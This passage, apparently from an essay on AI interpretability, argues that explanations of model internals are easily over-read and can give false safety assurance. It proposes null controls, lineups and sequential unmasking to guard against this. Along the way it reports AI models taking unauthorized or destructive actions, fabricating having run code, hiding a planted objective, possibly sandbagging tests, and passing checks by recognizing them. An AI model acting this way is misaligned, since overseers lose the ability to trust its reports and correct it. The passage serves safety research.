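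Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but "partly random" makes the comparison sound more damning than it is. In the third version, training could change the encoder freely, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. The limit on the decoder was also loose, requiring each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with the direction it is being trained to match. In a space the size of Gemma's, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning.

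The random encoder is a harder test of the labels, because a random direction largely determines when each feature is active. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is well below the share for the trained SAE, but it still means many random directions got convincing labels. This fits the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top sentences for random directions in BERT shared a clear theme.

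The team's other experiment gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew the correct answer. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs to recover them. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic data, in which some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

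The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. In that experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so finding just those is enough to rebuild much of the activity. An auditor looking at the SAE's output would see no sign of the missed features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

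### Over-reading by automatic labelers

In both studies, language models rather than people wrote and graded the labels. Researchers use this approach because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Language models can over-read too, even though they have no careers that depend on the result. GPT-4o-mini, which Korznikov and colleagues used, gave features of the partly random SAEs labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

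A labeler can see a pattern that isn't there, or describe a real pattern that reveals little about what the model has learned. Automatic grading catches the first error fairly well, because a label for a nonexistent pattern won't predict when the feature is active. That is why scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues scrambled the embeddings. The human annotators who found themes in a third of BERT's random sentence sets had no such check. But grading can't catch the second error, because a label can predict activity very well whether the pattern it describes comes from training or from the text itself.

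Many grading methods also accept labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels. The first column is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label, which is roughly what people check when they look at top-activating examples. The second is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. The third is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

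| Label | Active images that fit | Fitting images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The images that activate the neuron fit the label "animal" as well as they fit "pet", so only the last column shows which label is right.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. One randomly removes half of the cases a correct label applies to, and the other adds as many wrong cases as there were right ones. A sound score should drop in both tests. Only 5 of the 18 scores they tested passed, including ordinary correlation and the overlap measure in the table. When the researchers used a full set of inputs, correlation dropped for 99.9% of units in the test with added cases. It dropped for only 60% when they used the common shortcut of taking half of the examples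 from the top activations and half at random.

For example, suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and its label also fits another 1 in 10,000 that do not activate it. Half of the passages that fit the label then do not activate the feature. A grader who looks at 50 active passages and 50 random ones has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of these mismatches, so the label will almost always look perfect. Korznikov and colleagues graded labels on 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and Heap and colleagues used a type of ranking score that also failed the test with added cases. Trained and random features may therefore look similar partly because these scores are too insensitive to separate them.

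### Structure that comes from the data

One objection to all of these results is that a random network still contains something to find, because it passes on structure from its input. If a feature in a random network responds to the word "Tuesday", "Tuesday" is a correct label for it, and neither the SAE nor the labeler has made a mistake.

The mathematics supports this. Suppose that the input, x, is a mixture of a few ingredients out of many, such as the words in a sentence. Write z for the amounts of the ingredients and D for the directions that represent them, so that x = Dz. A layer of random weights, W, turns this into

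Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the ingredients and their amounts the same, so an SAE that could find the ingredients before the layer has a fair chance of finding them after it. Real networks also have steps that don't follow this rule, but in small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved the structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

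So the reply is largely correct, and it shows where the over-reading happens. "This feature responds to Tuesday" can be true of a random network. "The model has learned a concept of Tuesday" can't be, and the first statement is no evidence for the second unless a random network would have given a different result. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list it as an open problem to work out which structures come from the input data, which from the model's processing, and which from the minds of the researchers. A null control with a random network helps with the first two by measuring

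what training added = score on the trained network − average score on random networks

A method's advantage over guessing can be much larger than its advantage over the same method applied to a randomized network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular kind of information from a network's activity. The probes were first used on BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the randomized copies, because the embeddings already carry much of that information.

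In a third experiment, probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Someone who compared the trained model only with guessing might have concluded that all of its layers had worked out where places are, when most of that information was already in the embeddings.

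To decide whether a trained network's advantage could be luck, the paper uses this formula:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore needs little computation, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes too far in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain after it. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one in 20 networks that have learned nothing will still pass. Testing 12 layers separately creates a smaller version of the salmon study's multiple-comparisons problem, and the chance of at least one false alarm could be 46% if the layers behave independently.

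The choice of null also determines what the control can show. Comparing a trained model with one that has random layers but trained embeddings shows what the trained layers added, while comparing it with a fully randomized model shows what training added as a whole. Neither comparison is much use to an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective, because any trained model differs from a random one in many harmless ways. That auditor needs a trained model without the objective as the control. Cooney and colleagues used one when they put their questions to the ordinary version of Llama, and the results showed that a confession was no evidence of the planted objective.

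### Several explanations that fit equally well

Null controls leave one problem untouched, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the deepest of four. The paper starts from a version of BERT with entirely random weights. The analysis took 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between the main directions of activity in each layer and whether the review was positive. Several were nominally significant, and a probe also did better than chance. The paper readily admits that correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. It uses the example to separate ways of going wrong that people often lump together:

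| Failure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, settings or random seed, or on uncorrected tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the system badly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim, as when a probe can read a concept and researchers conclude that the network uses it |

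Ordinary statistical care deals with estimation error, and null controls deal with much of the mismatch, but non-identifiability is harder to address. The paper shows why with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

The explanation that the network works through A passes a standard test for this kind of claim, because every output is still correct when a researcher switches off B. The explanation that it works through B passes the same test with A switched off. Both are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one. Comparing the network with random networks wouldn't help either, because both explanations describe something that it really can do.

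Only a different kind of experiment can tell these explanations apart. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but it would stay 0 if the network used only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the explanation that the network uses both.

Large networks also have backup pathways that can depend on the context, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between candidate explanations. An auditor who switches off a suspicious component and sees no change in behavior has not shown that the component does nothing. Biderman and colleagues note a related difficulty: SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features, and a reader who sees only one set cannot know what the others would have looked like.

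The paper argues that even if every network implements one true algorithm, researchers can't identify it by looking harder unless the evidence singles it out, and for the most common methods it does not. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or at least saying that there are others. Researchers who report only one have to choose it somehow, and it is easy to choose one that matches what they expected.

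## How over-reading can produce false assurance about safety

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new coding model. A reviewer reads an activation verbalizer's description of the model's activity at the end of a task: "anticipating that the checker will approve the result". This could mean that the model was trying to write code that passes its tests, or that it was looking for something that would satisfy the checker without working. A reviewer who expects the model to be safe will probably choose the harmless reading. If the people who decide on the release count that reading as independent evidence, they will be more confident in the model than they should be.

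The story is invented, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Ambiguous explanations are common. In the experiment with walking figures, people's expectations changed what they reported, especially in heavy noise. In the experiment with bets on faces and scenes, their hopes also changed what they reported, though Wolf and colleagues found no sign that rewards change what people see. The step from interpreting an explanation to making a decision has the least direct evidence, but it requires only an easy mistake about probability, and nobody in the story has to be careless or dishonest to make it.

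### What a benign reading is worth

How much a benign reading should reassure anyone depends on how often unsafe models would get one too:

odds of unsafe after = odds of unsafe before × (share of unsafe models that look benign / share of safe models that look benign)

Suppose that 5% of models like this one are unsafe, and that explanations look benign to the reviewer for 90% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 such models.

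| Reading | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Worrying | 95 | 10 | 9.5% |

A benign reading should therefore lower the risk only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. But suppose the reviewer believes that only 10% of unsafe models would look benign. The reviewer then expects 5 unsafe models among those with benign readings, when there are actually 40, and puts the risk at 0.6%. A developer that releases models with an estimated risk below 1% would release this one.

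The reviewer started with the right risk and did the arithmetic correctly. Their only mistake was about what explanations of unsafe models look like. This is an easy mistake to make because few reviewers have read many explanations of models they knew to be dangerous. They have to imagine them, and they expect a deceptive model to produce descriptions like "planning to mislead the user". A mild phrase about a checker looks reassuring by comparison.

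Unsafe models may look ordinary. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama with a planted objective. It denied having the objective about as often as the ordinary version did, so its denials were not evidence that the objective was absent.

### Counting the expectation twice

The reviewer should count their expectation once, as the 5% starting risk. If that expectation is also why the phrase about the checker looked harmless, the reviewer has counted it twice without noticing.

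Signal detection theory can show how a lean towards "benign" weakens a benign reading. If "benign" is a yes and a safe model is the signal, the reviewer's rates of 90% for safe models and 80% for unsafe ones correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.44 and a criterion (c) of −1.06, a strong lean towards "benign". A reviewer with the same sensitivity and no lean would find 59% of safe models and 41% of unsafe ones benign. A benign reading should lower the risk to 3.6% if it comes from this second reviewer, but only to 4.5% if it comes from the first. So the more readily someone finds explanations benign, the less each benign finding should lower the risk. A worrying reading, by contrast, should raise the risk more if it comes from the first reviewer (to 9.5%) than if it comes from the second (to 7.0%).

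Leaning towards "benign" can be reasonable. A reviewer who only wanted to guess right as often as possible would do best to call every model safe without looking, since that is right 95% of the time. The reviewer in the example, who uses the explanations, is right 86.5% of the time. But a reviewer who calls every model safe provides no information about any of them. The double count happens when someone treats a best guess, which already includes the expectation that most models are safe, as an observation.

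False assurance can also arise between two people who each reason well. Suppose the reviewer works out the 4.5% risk correctly and reports odds of about 21 to 1 that the model is safe. A release committee that also starts from a 5% risk, or odds of 19 to 1, treats the reviewer's odds as new evidence and multiplies them by its own, getting about 400 to 1, a risk of 0.25%. The committee has counted the same 5% twice, because nobody told it that the reviewer's figure already included that starting estimate.

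Published risk assessments often combine past experience with new findings. For example, a chapter of evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, begins with "Background expectations", which include experience with earlier models. Past experience is evidence and belongs there, but it would be counted twice if the people who interpreted the new findings had also used it to decide what the ambiguous ones meant. Stating it openly makes double counting easier to avoid.

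### When several reviewers agree

A developer might ask three reviewers to judge an explanation instead of one. If all three find it benign, how much assurance their agreement adds depends on whether they could have disagreed.

| What the developer assumes | Risk after one benign reading | Risk after three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of unsafe models look benign, and the reviewers always agree | 4.5% | 4.5% |
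| 80% look benign, and each reviewer errs independently | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% look benign, and each reviewer errs independently | 0.6% | 0.007% |

Real reviewers probably fall between the first two rows, because colleagues who have worked on the same model, heard the same opinions about it and hope it will be released tend to interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way. In the last row, a developer who is wrong about both the explanations and the reviewers concludes that the risk is about 1 in 14,000.

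Choosing reviewers with different expectations would help with some of this, but they would still read the same explanation. If the verbalizer left out the most important part of the model's activity, all three would miss it. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the readers of reasoning text had no common history, yet they often agreed on a wrong answer, apparently because the text suggested it.

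### When a search finds nothing

A reviewer may also have to interpret a report that something was not found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks through their internal parts, and suggests that false confidence may be the field's most insidious risk. In its hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no "deception circuit", meaning no group of connected parts that produces deception. Such a circuit could still exist in the 70% that the team did not examine.

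How far such a report should lower the risk depends on how much the team searched and on how likely it was to recognize the circuit if it came across it:

chance of missing it = 1 − (share searched × chance of recognizing it)

The table again starts from a 5% risk. It assumes that every unsafe model has such a circuit, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team never sees one in a safe model.

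| Share searched | Chance of recognizing it | Risk after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 50% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1% |

The team would have to be about 81% likely to find a circuit if one exists to bring the risk down to 1%, and about 98% likely to bring it down to 0.1%.

These figures are probably too favorable, because a team rarely searches at random. Barez and colleagues describe a team that examines the 1,000 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features most relevant to malicious behavior and finds that none of them causes deception. A feature that the team skipped because of its harmless label could still contribute to deception. By over-reading that label, the team would have given itself false assurance about safety.

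Nobody has a good way to measure the share searched, and Barez and colleagues assume a figure for their example. The share of a model's activity that an SAE can rebuild could greatly overstate it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. A feature for deception might be rare, so an SAE could miss it.

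Even a thorough search of an SAE examines only a substitute for the model. The SAE could reproduce the model's activity by a different route, so Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanism missing from the SAE could still exist in the model. Careful work on the network itself can also be incomplete. They give the example of small networks trained on a type of abstract algebra. One team explained in 2023 how the networks worked, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

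One recommendation is that teams report what they examined, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of components that scored highest for influence on the output. This is much better than saying "no deception circuit exists", though a reader who hopes for good news can still take it as a cautious way of saying the same thing.

### False alarms about safety

The same mistake can make a safe model look dangerous. In the example with 1,000 models, a worrying reading should raise the estimated risk from 5% to 9.5%, and about nine in ten worrying readings come from safe models. The reviewer who thinks 90% of unsafe models look worrying would put the risk at 32%. Someone who overestimates how well explanations separate safe models from unsafe ones will give too much weight to both reassuring and worrying readings.

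In the system card, a report released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were "transgressive". This could be right, but a model's activity might also represent rule-breaking whenever the text it is processing involves rule-breaking, as it presumably would when the model reads about a burglary. To conclude that the model is aware of doing wrong, researchers would have to compare its activity during its own transgressions with its activity when it reads about someone else's.

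Whether readers err towards alarm or reassurance depends on what they expect, what they stand to gain, and what they have been asked to find. Players of an auditing game know that the model probably has a secret, and they win by finding it, so they have reason to see secrets in vague descriptions. A team about to release a product has reason to read such descriptions as harmless. If a model can be released unless someone finds a problem, ambiguous explanations also favor release.

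A false alarm usually leads to more tests, which may reveal the mistake. Mistakenly reading an explanation as benign gives people a reason to stop testing, so the error may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. But false alarms also delay useful models, and a team that has investigated many of them may dismiss the next one.

### Experiments on explanations and approval

The most relevant experiments do not show overseers approving an unsafe model because of an explanation. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, people rated the faulty classifier lower when they had explanations, which counts against the idea. But the participants had no stake in the classifiers, and the explanations often contained something visibly odd, so the findings may not apply to an overseer who wants to approve a model and sees nothing odd.

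*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) is more relevant to how false assurance might start. In its experiment, participants decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations for a shift plan, with or without explanations. When they had an explanation, they spent significantly more time looking at it and less time looking at the plan. The paper concludes that the explanation replaced independent checking and worked as "a reassurance cue". But participants didn't accept significantly more recommendations and weren't significantly more confident. Although the eye movements show that people checked the plan less, they don't show that people approved worse plans. A good explanation could reduce checking without doing any harm.

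Explanations can also help people catch errors when there is something to check them against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people assessed factual claims with an AI's help and could see both its explanation and the evidence. Some noticed mistakes because the two did not match. Participants also reported using explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%). A reviewer who reads a description of a model's hidden activity usually has no such evidence to compare it with.

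### Explanations in actual safety decisions

Developers increasingly justify their decisions in writing, sometimes with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough to cause such harm, and that Gemini lacked one or the other.

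This safety case relied on the same kind of inference from absence, although its evidence was the model's behavior on test tasks rather than explanations of the model's internals. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with a team of six each working about one day a week for three months. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the comparison a likelihood ratio makes.

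One analysis found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use, which the safety case needed. It reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. It also noted that nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The test results could be accurate and still not justify the claim about actual use.

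The safety case also relied on a premise that sounded right, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It described the supporting evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy and no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They easily found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily.

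The reviewers warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. To counter this, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe. This approach is sensible, but it can bias the reviewers too, so their objections also need checking. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had published it only as research, so the example illustrates how such an argument can go wrong without establishing that a release depended on one.

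A safety case can also exist without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that writing a good safety case once showed that its writers understood the system. They worry that this is less true now that developers work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers state what they understand and show that they can explain it, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

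Asking decision-makers for predictions is especially relevant to over-reading. It resembles counterfactual simulatability, but it tests the person who signs the approval rather than the explanation. Someone who only found an explanation plausible should do badly on it. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried them on anyone, so we don't know whether the tests would identify people who only feel well informed.

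Anthropic's system cards describe how explanations of a model's internals are used before its release. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, an AI investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of an activation verbalizer, looking for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it had said or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed. In one pattern, the model seemed to believe it was in a test and took an unauthorized action anyway. In another, it seemed to know it was breaking a rule and described what it had done as routine.

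Anthropic concluded that these patterns were consistent with what it had seen in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. This may well be right, but the card's account of this analysis does not report how often each pattern occurred, how often the same method finds such patterns in unremarkable transcripts, or what kind of finding would have been significant. Resemblance to earlier models is good evidence if those models have since behaved well in wide use. It is much weaker if people judged the earlier models harmless by reading similar descriptions in a similar way, because the new judgment then relies on the old one.

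In one of the card's examples, a coding session, the model reported that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. Anyone can tell from the transcript that this was false, because the model had no tools for running code. The verbalizer adds descriptions of the model's activity at that point, including the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic takes these descriptions to mean that the model was aware of the fabrication. That is plausible, and several descriptions pointed the same way, but the activity may only have reflected that no code had run, which the verbalizer then turned into a story about knowing deceit.

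These readings contributed to Anthropic's updated risk assessment for the release. Anthropic wrote that nothing in the card's alignment chapter, which includes the analysis of internals, implied more risk than its previous most capable model had posed. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he says Anthropic should make clear what result on its biology tests would have crossed the threshold. The same complaint applies to explanations. If a developer doesn't decide in advance what would cross the threshold, its expectations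 can easily lead it to conclude that the actual result falls short.

### Explanations as one line of evidence among several

The obvious objection is that no serious developer approves a model based on one explanation alone. Anthropic writes that two of the main claims in its risk argument each rest on "several convergent subclaims". Barez and colleagues recommend interpretability as one part of a layered defense that also includes behavioral tests. On this view, several lines of evidence are unlikely to all be wrong together, even if each one can be wrong.

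This is a good reply if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer runs three checks, and each passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. If the checks fail independently, only one unsafe model in eight passes all three, and the risk falls from 5% to about 0.7%. If the same half of the unsafe models pass every check, the first check lowers the risk to 2.6% and the other two add nothing. An unsafe model could pass many behavioral tests just because it recognizes tests and behaves well in them. It could also pass many checks because the same team reads all the results and expects them to be fine.

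Safety checks can be less independent than their number suggests. Barrett, Bloomfield and their fellow reviewers thought this was true of Google DeepMind's stealth tests, and they did not publish numerical scores for the strength of the evidence, partly because the pieces overlapped. In Anthropic's September analysis, the investigator read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. That is a sensible way to learn more about known problems, but it could do little to make up for failures in the monitoring, because the verbalizer would probably never have been used on a dangerous behavior that the monitoring had missed completely.

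An outside opinion can also depend on the developer's information. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR disclosed this, so readers can judge how much its agreement adds to Anthropic's own assessment.

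An explanation also has to give people information they could not get from the rest of the evidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures this by how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with people's unaided judgments plus the explanation than with those judgments alone. By this measure, the explanations in earlier experiments on judging the sentiment of texts added very little, which helps explain why they had barely improved people's answers. The AI agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested had a similar problem, because nearly everything useful in the verbalizer's descriptions was already in the conversation.

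In at least one case, other evidence has overridden a reassuring argument. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

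## Protocols that guard against over-reading

Most protocols against over-reading either withhold information from the reviewer, such as which explanation is real, or have the reviewer write something down before learning more. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from statistics, forensic science and medicine, and few of the experiments involved judging whether an AI system was safe.

### Lineups

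*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) adapts the police lineup into a test for graphs. Software makes 19 null graphs from data that lack the pattern of interest and places the real graph among them at random. A viewer who has never seen the real graph picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lack the pattern, the viewer has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of picking the real graph. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) recommends the method as protection against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in noise.

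Some graphs would mislead almost any reader by making random groups look separate. Course slides from CUSO (2015), a group of Swiss universities, show 48 wasps falling into four neat groups according to 40 measurements of gene activity. With nearly as many measurements as wasps, software can find a viewpoint that separates even randomly assigned groups. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) mentions a published study in which researchers read too much into a graph of this type when the groups did not differ. A lineup exposes the problem, because the groups look just as separate after someone shuffles the labels and redraws the graph. Researchers who look for groups in a language model's activations run the same risk, since each activation consists of thousands of numbers and there may be few examples.

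For a saliency map, the 19 null maps could be made by applying the same method to the same photograph, using networks with random weights. A reviewer who sees only the husky map finds a dog in it and is satisfied, but might find a dog in all 20 maps if shown the lineup. A lineup therefore guards against material that looks meaningful whatever the system does. It also limits wishful thinking, because a reviewer who wants the real map to look good doesn't know which one it is.

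One reviewer is not enough for a firm conclusion. The chance that at least two of five independent reviewers pick the real explanation by luck is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023, or 2.3%

However, reviewers who look at the same lineup are not independent. If one map has a striking blob by chance, it will probably attract all five of them, and one time in 20 that map will be the real one. If the reviewers always agreed, five correct picks would be no better evidence than one. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, worked out how to allow for some plots being more eye-catching than others. With the example level of unevenness in the software package *vinference*, the chance that at least two of five reviewers pick the real map by luck rises from 2.3% to about 6.4%.

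When reviewers share a lineup, their picks are not independent, and correcting for this can make a large difference. In *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014), 72 people looked at one lineup of 20 graphs about the 2012 US presidential election. One graph showed the real result, and the other 19 showed results simulated from the polls. Twelve people picked the real one. If their picks had been independent, the probability of at least 12 people choosing it by chance would have been about 0.02%. Adjusting for the shared lineup raised it to 0.77%. Giving each reviewer different null maps removes some of the dependence, and giving each a different photograph as well removes more, because a single real map can also look unusual by chance.

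Lineups miss many real patterns. Li and colleagues had 443 people make 7,974 judgments of lineups showing a statistical model's errors, which should have no pattern if the model fits. When the model had left out a curve, a standard statistical test detected the problem 69% of the time and viewers detected it 32% of the time. When the errors were unevenly spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. Li and colleagues see this as a point in favor of lineups, since many of the problems that viewers missed were too small to matter, but an overseer can't assume the same of a faint sign of deception.

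Reviewers of AI explanations could miss as much. The reviewer from the first example, with a d′ (sensitivity) of 1.37, would pick the real map out of 20 only about 34% of the time. If five such reviewers worked independently, the chance that at least two would pick it is only 55%. A failed lineup is therefore a reason not to rely on an explanation, but it doesn't mean the model lacks what the explanation seemed to show.

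Passing doesn't prove an interpretation right either. The reviewer may pick out the real map only because it is smoother or brighter than the null maps. Li and colleagues advise removing labels and other elements that could reveal which graph is real. Even if the reviewer picks the real map because the red area closely follows the dog, the lineup shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, and the network could still be using the dog's collar.

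As with other null controls, the null explanations have to fit the claim being tested. If the claim is that a description of a model's activity shows the model is safe, the other 19 descriptions should come from models known to be unsafe. If the reviewer can't tell the new model's description from the other 19, it gives no reason to think the new model is safe.

The main difficulty with lineups is finding new viewers. Buja and colleagues point out that an analyst can run a lineup on themselves only once, because afterwards they will recognize the real graph. A small safety team would soon run out of members who hadn't seen the explanation. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) replaces the viewers with a program that scores how far each graph departs from a good one. The program typically needs at least 100 null graphs for a stable cutoff, but fatigue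 and memory of earlier graphs don't affect its scores. Before using a similar program on AI explanations, researchers would have to show that it detects what matters to an overseer.

Buja and colleagues propose a second protocol, the "Rorschach", named after the inkblot test. A viewer looks at a series of null graphs and reports any patterns, and the share of graphs with a reported pattern is that viewer's false alarm rate. The viewer must not know that every graph is null, or they will stop taking the task seriously, so the organizer may include the real graph with some fixed probability. The protocol measures over-reading but does not reduce it. Still, it would provide a false alarm rate, which most evaluations of AI explanations lack, and a team could run it with explanations it has already made for null controls.

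### Sequential unmasking

A lineup doesn't help much when the reviewer needs to interpret a single explanation in detail. Forensic examiners have this problem when they compare a blurred fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one. If they look at the suspect's print first, they may then find the same features in the blurred one. The FBI made an error of this kind when it wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review found that circular reasoning had played a role. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that the FBI's laboratory then moved towards a fixed order of work.

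Forensic scientists proposed such an order for DNA evidence in 2008 and called it *Sequential Unmasking*. Dror, Thompson and colleagues published a more general version in 2015. The examiner studies the evidence from the scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's material. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far examiners may revise their first analysis and requires them to document any changes.

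A later version covers all the information an examiner needs. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists three criteria for ordering it. The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information should come first. A handwriting expert, for example, forms an opinion about the letters in the disputed document before seeing how the suspect writes.

Someone reviewing a verbalizer's description could work in the same way:

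1. The reviewer reads the description and the passage it describes, without knowing which model produced them, how it did on other safety tests or what colleagues think.
2. The reviewer writes down every reading that seems possible and how likely each one is.
3. A colleague reveals the remaining information one item at a time.
4. The reviewer records each change of mind and the item that caused it.

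For the description "anticipating that the checker will approve the result", the reviewer would have to write down both the harmless and the worrying reading at the second step. If the reviewer then learns that the model passed every other test and settles on the harmless reading, the record shows that the other tests caused the change. A release committee could then use the initial reading as new evidence and count the other tests separately. This addresses the effect of expectation, particularly the mistake of counting it twice.

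*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* provides good evidence for the bias that the procedure is meant to block. Participants compared a photograph of an unknown criminal with three faces that a computer had supposedly matched to it. Some read that one of the three people had committed similar crimes, and others saw a computer-generated similarity score for each face. Both kinds of information were random, yet both changed which faces looked most similar to participants. In the two tasks, 57% and 74% of participants identified one of the three as the criminal, although all three were presumably innocent.

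This shows that hiding irrelevant information is sensible, but it doesn't measure how many errors the full procedure prevents. AI oversight would need separate evidence because the material is so different. Fingerprint examiners can describe ridges without knowing the case, but many explanations make little sense without context, and that context often creates the expectation. A reviewer who works for the developer will also know a lot about the model before the first step.

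Unmasking does not help when an explanation misleads at first sight. If a heat map looks like a dog because the method highlights edges, an unbiased reviewer will still record a dog, just earlier. But the procedure requires only a second person to control the information and some extra writing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that an AI team could adapt.

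### Written predictions and criteria set in advance

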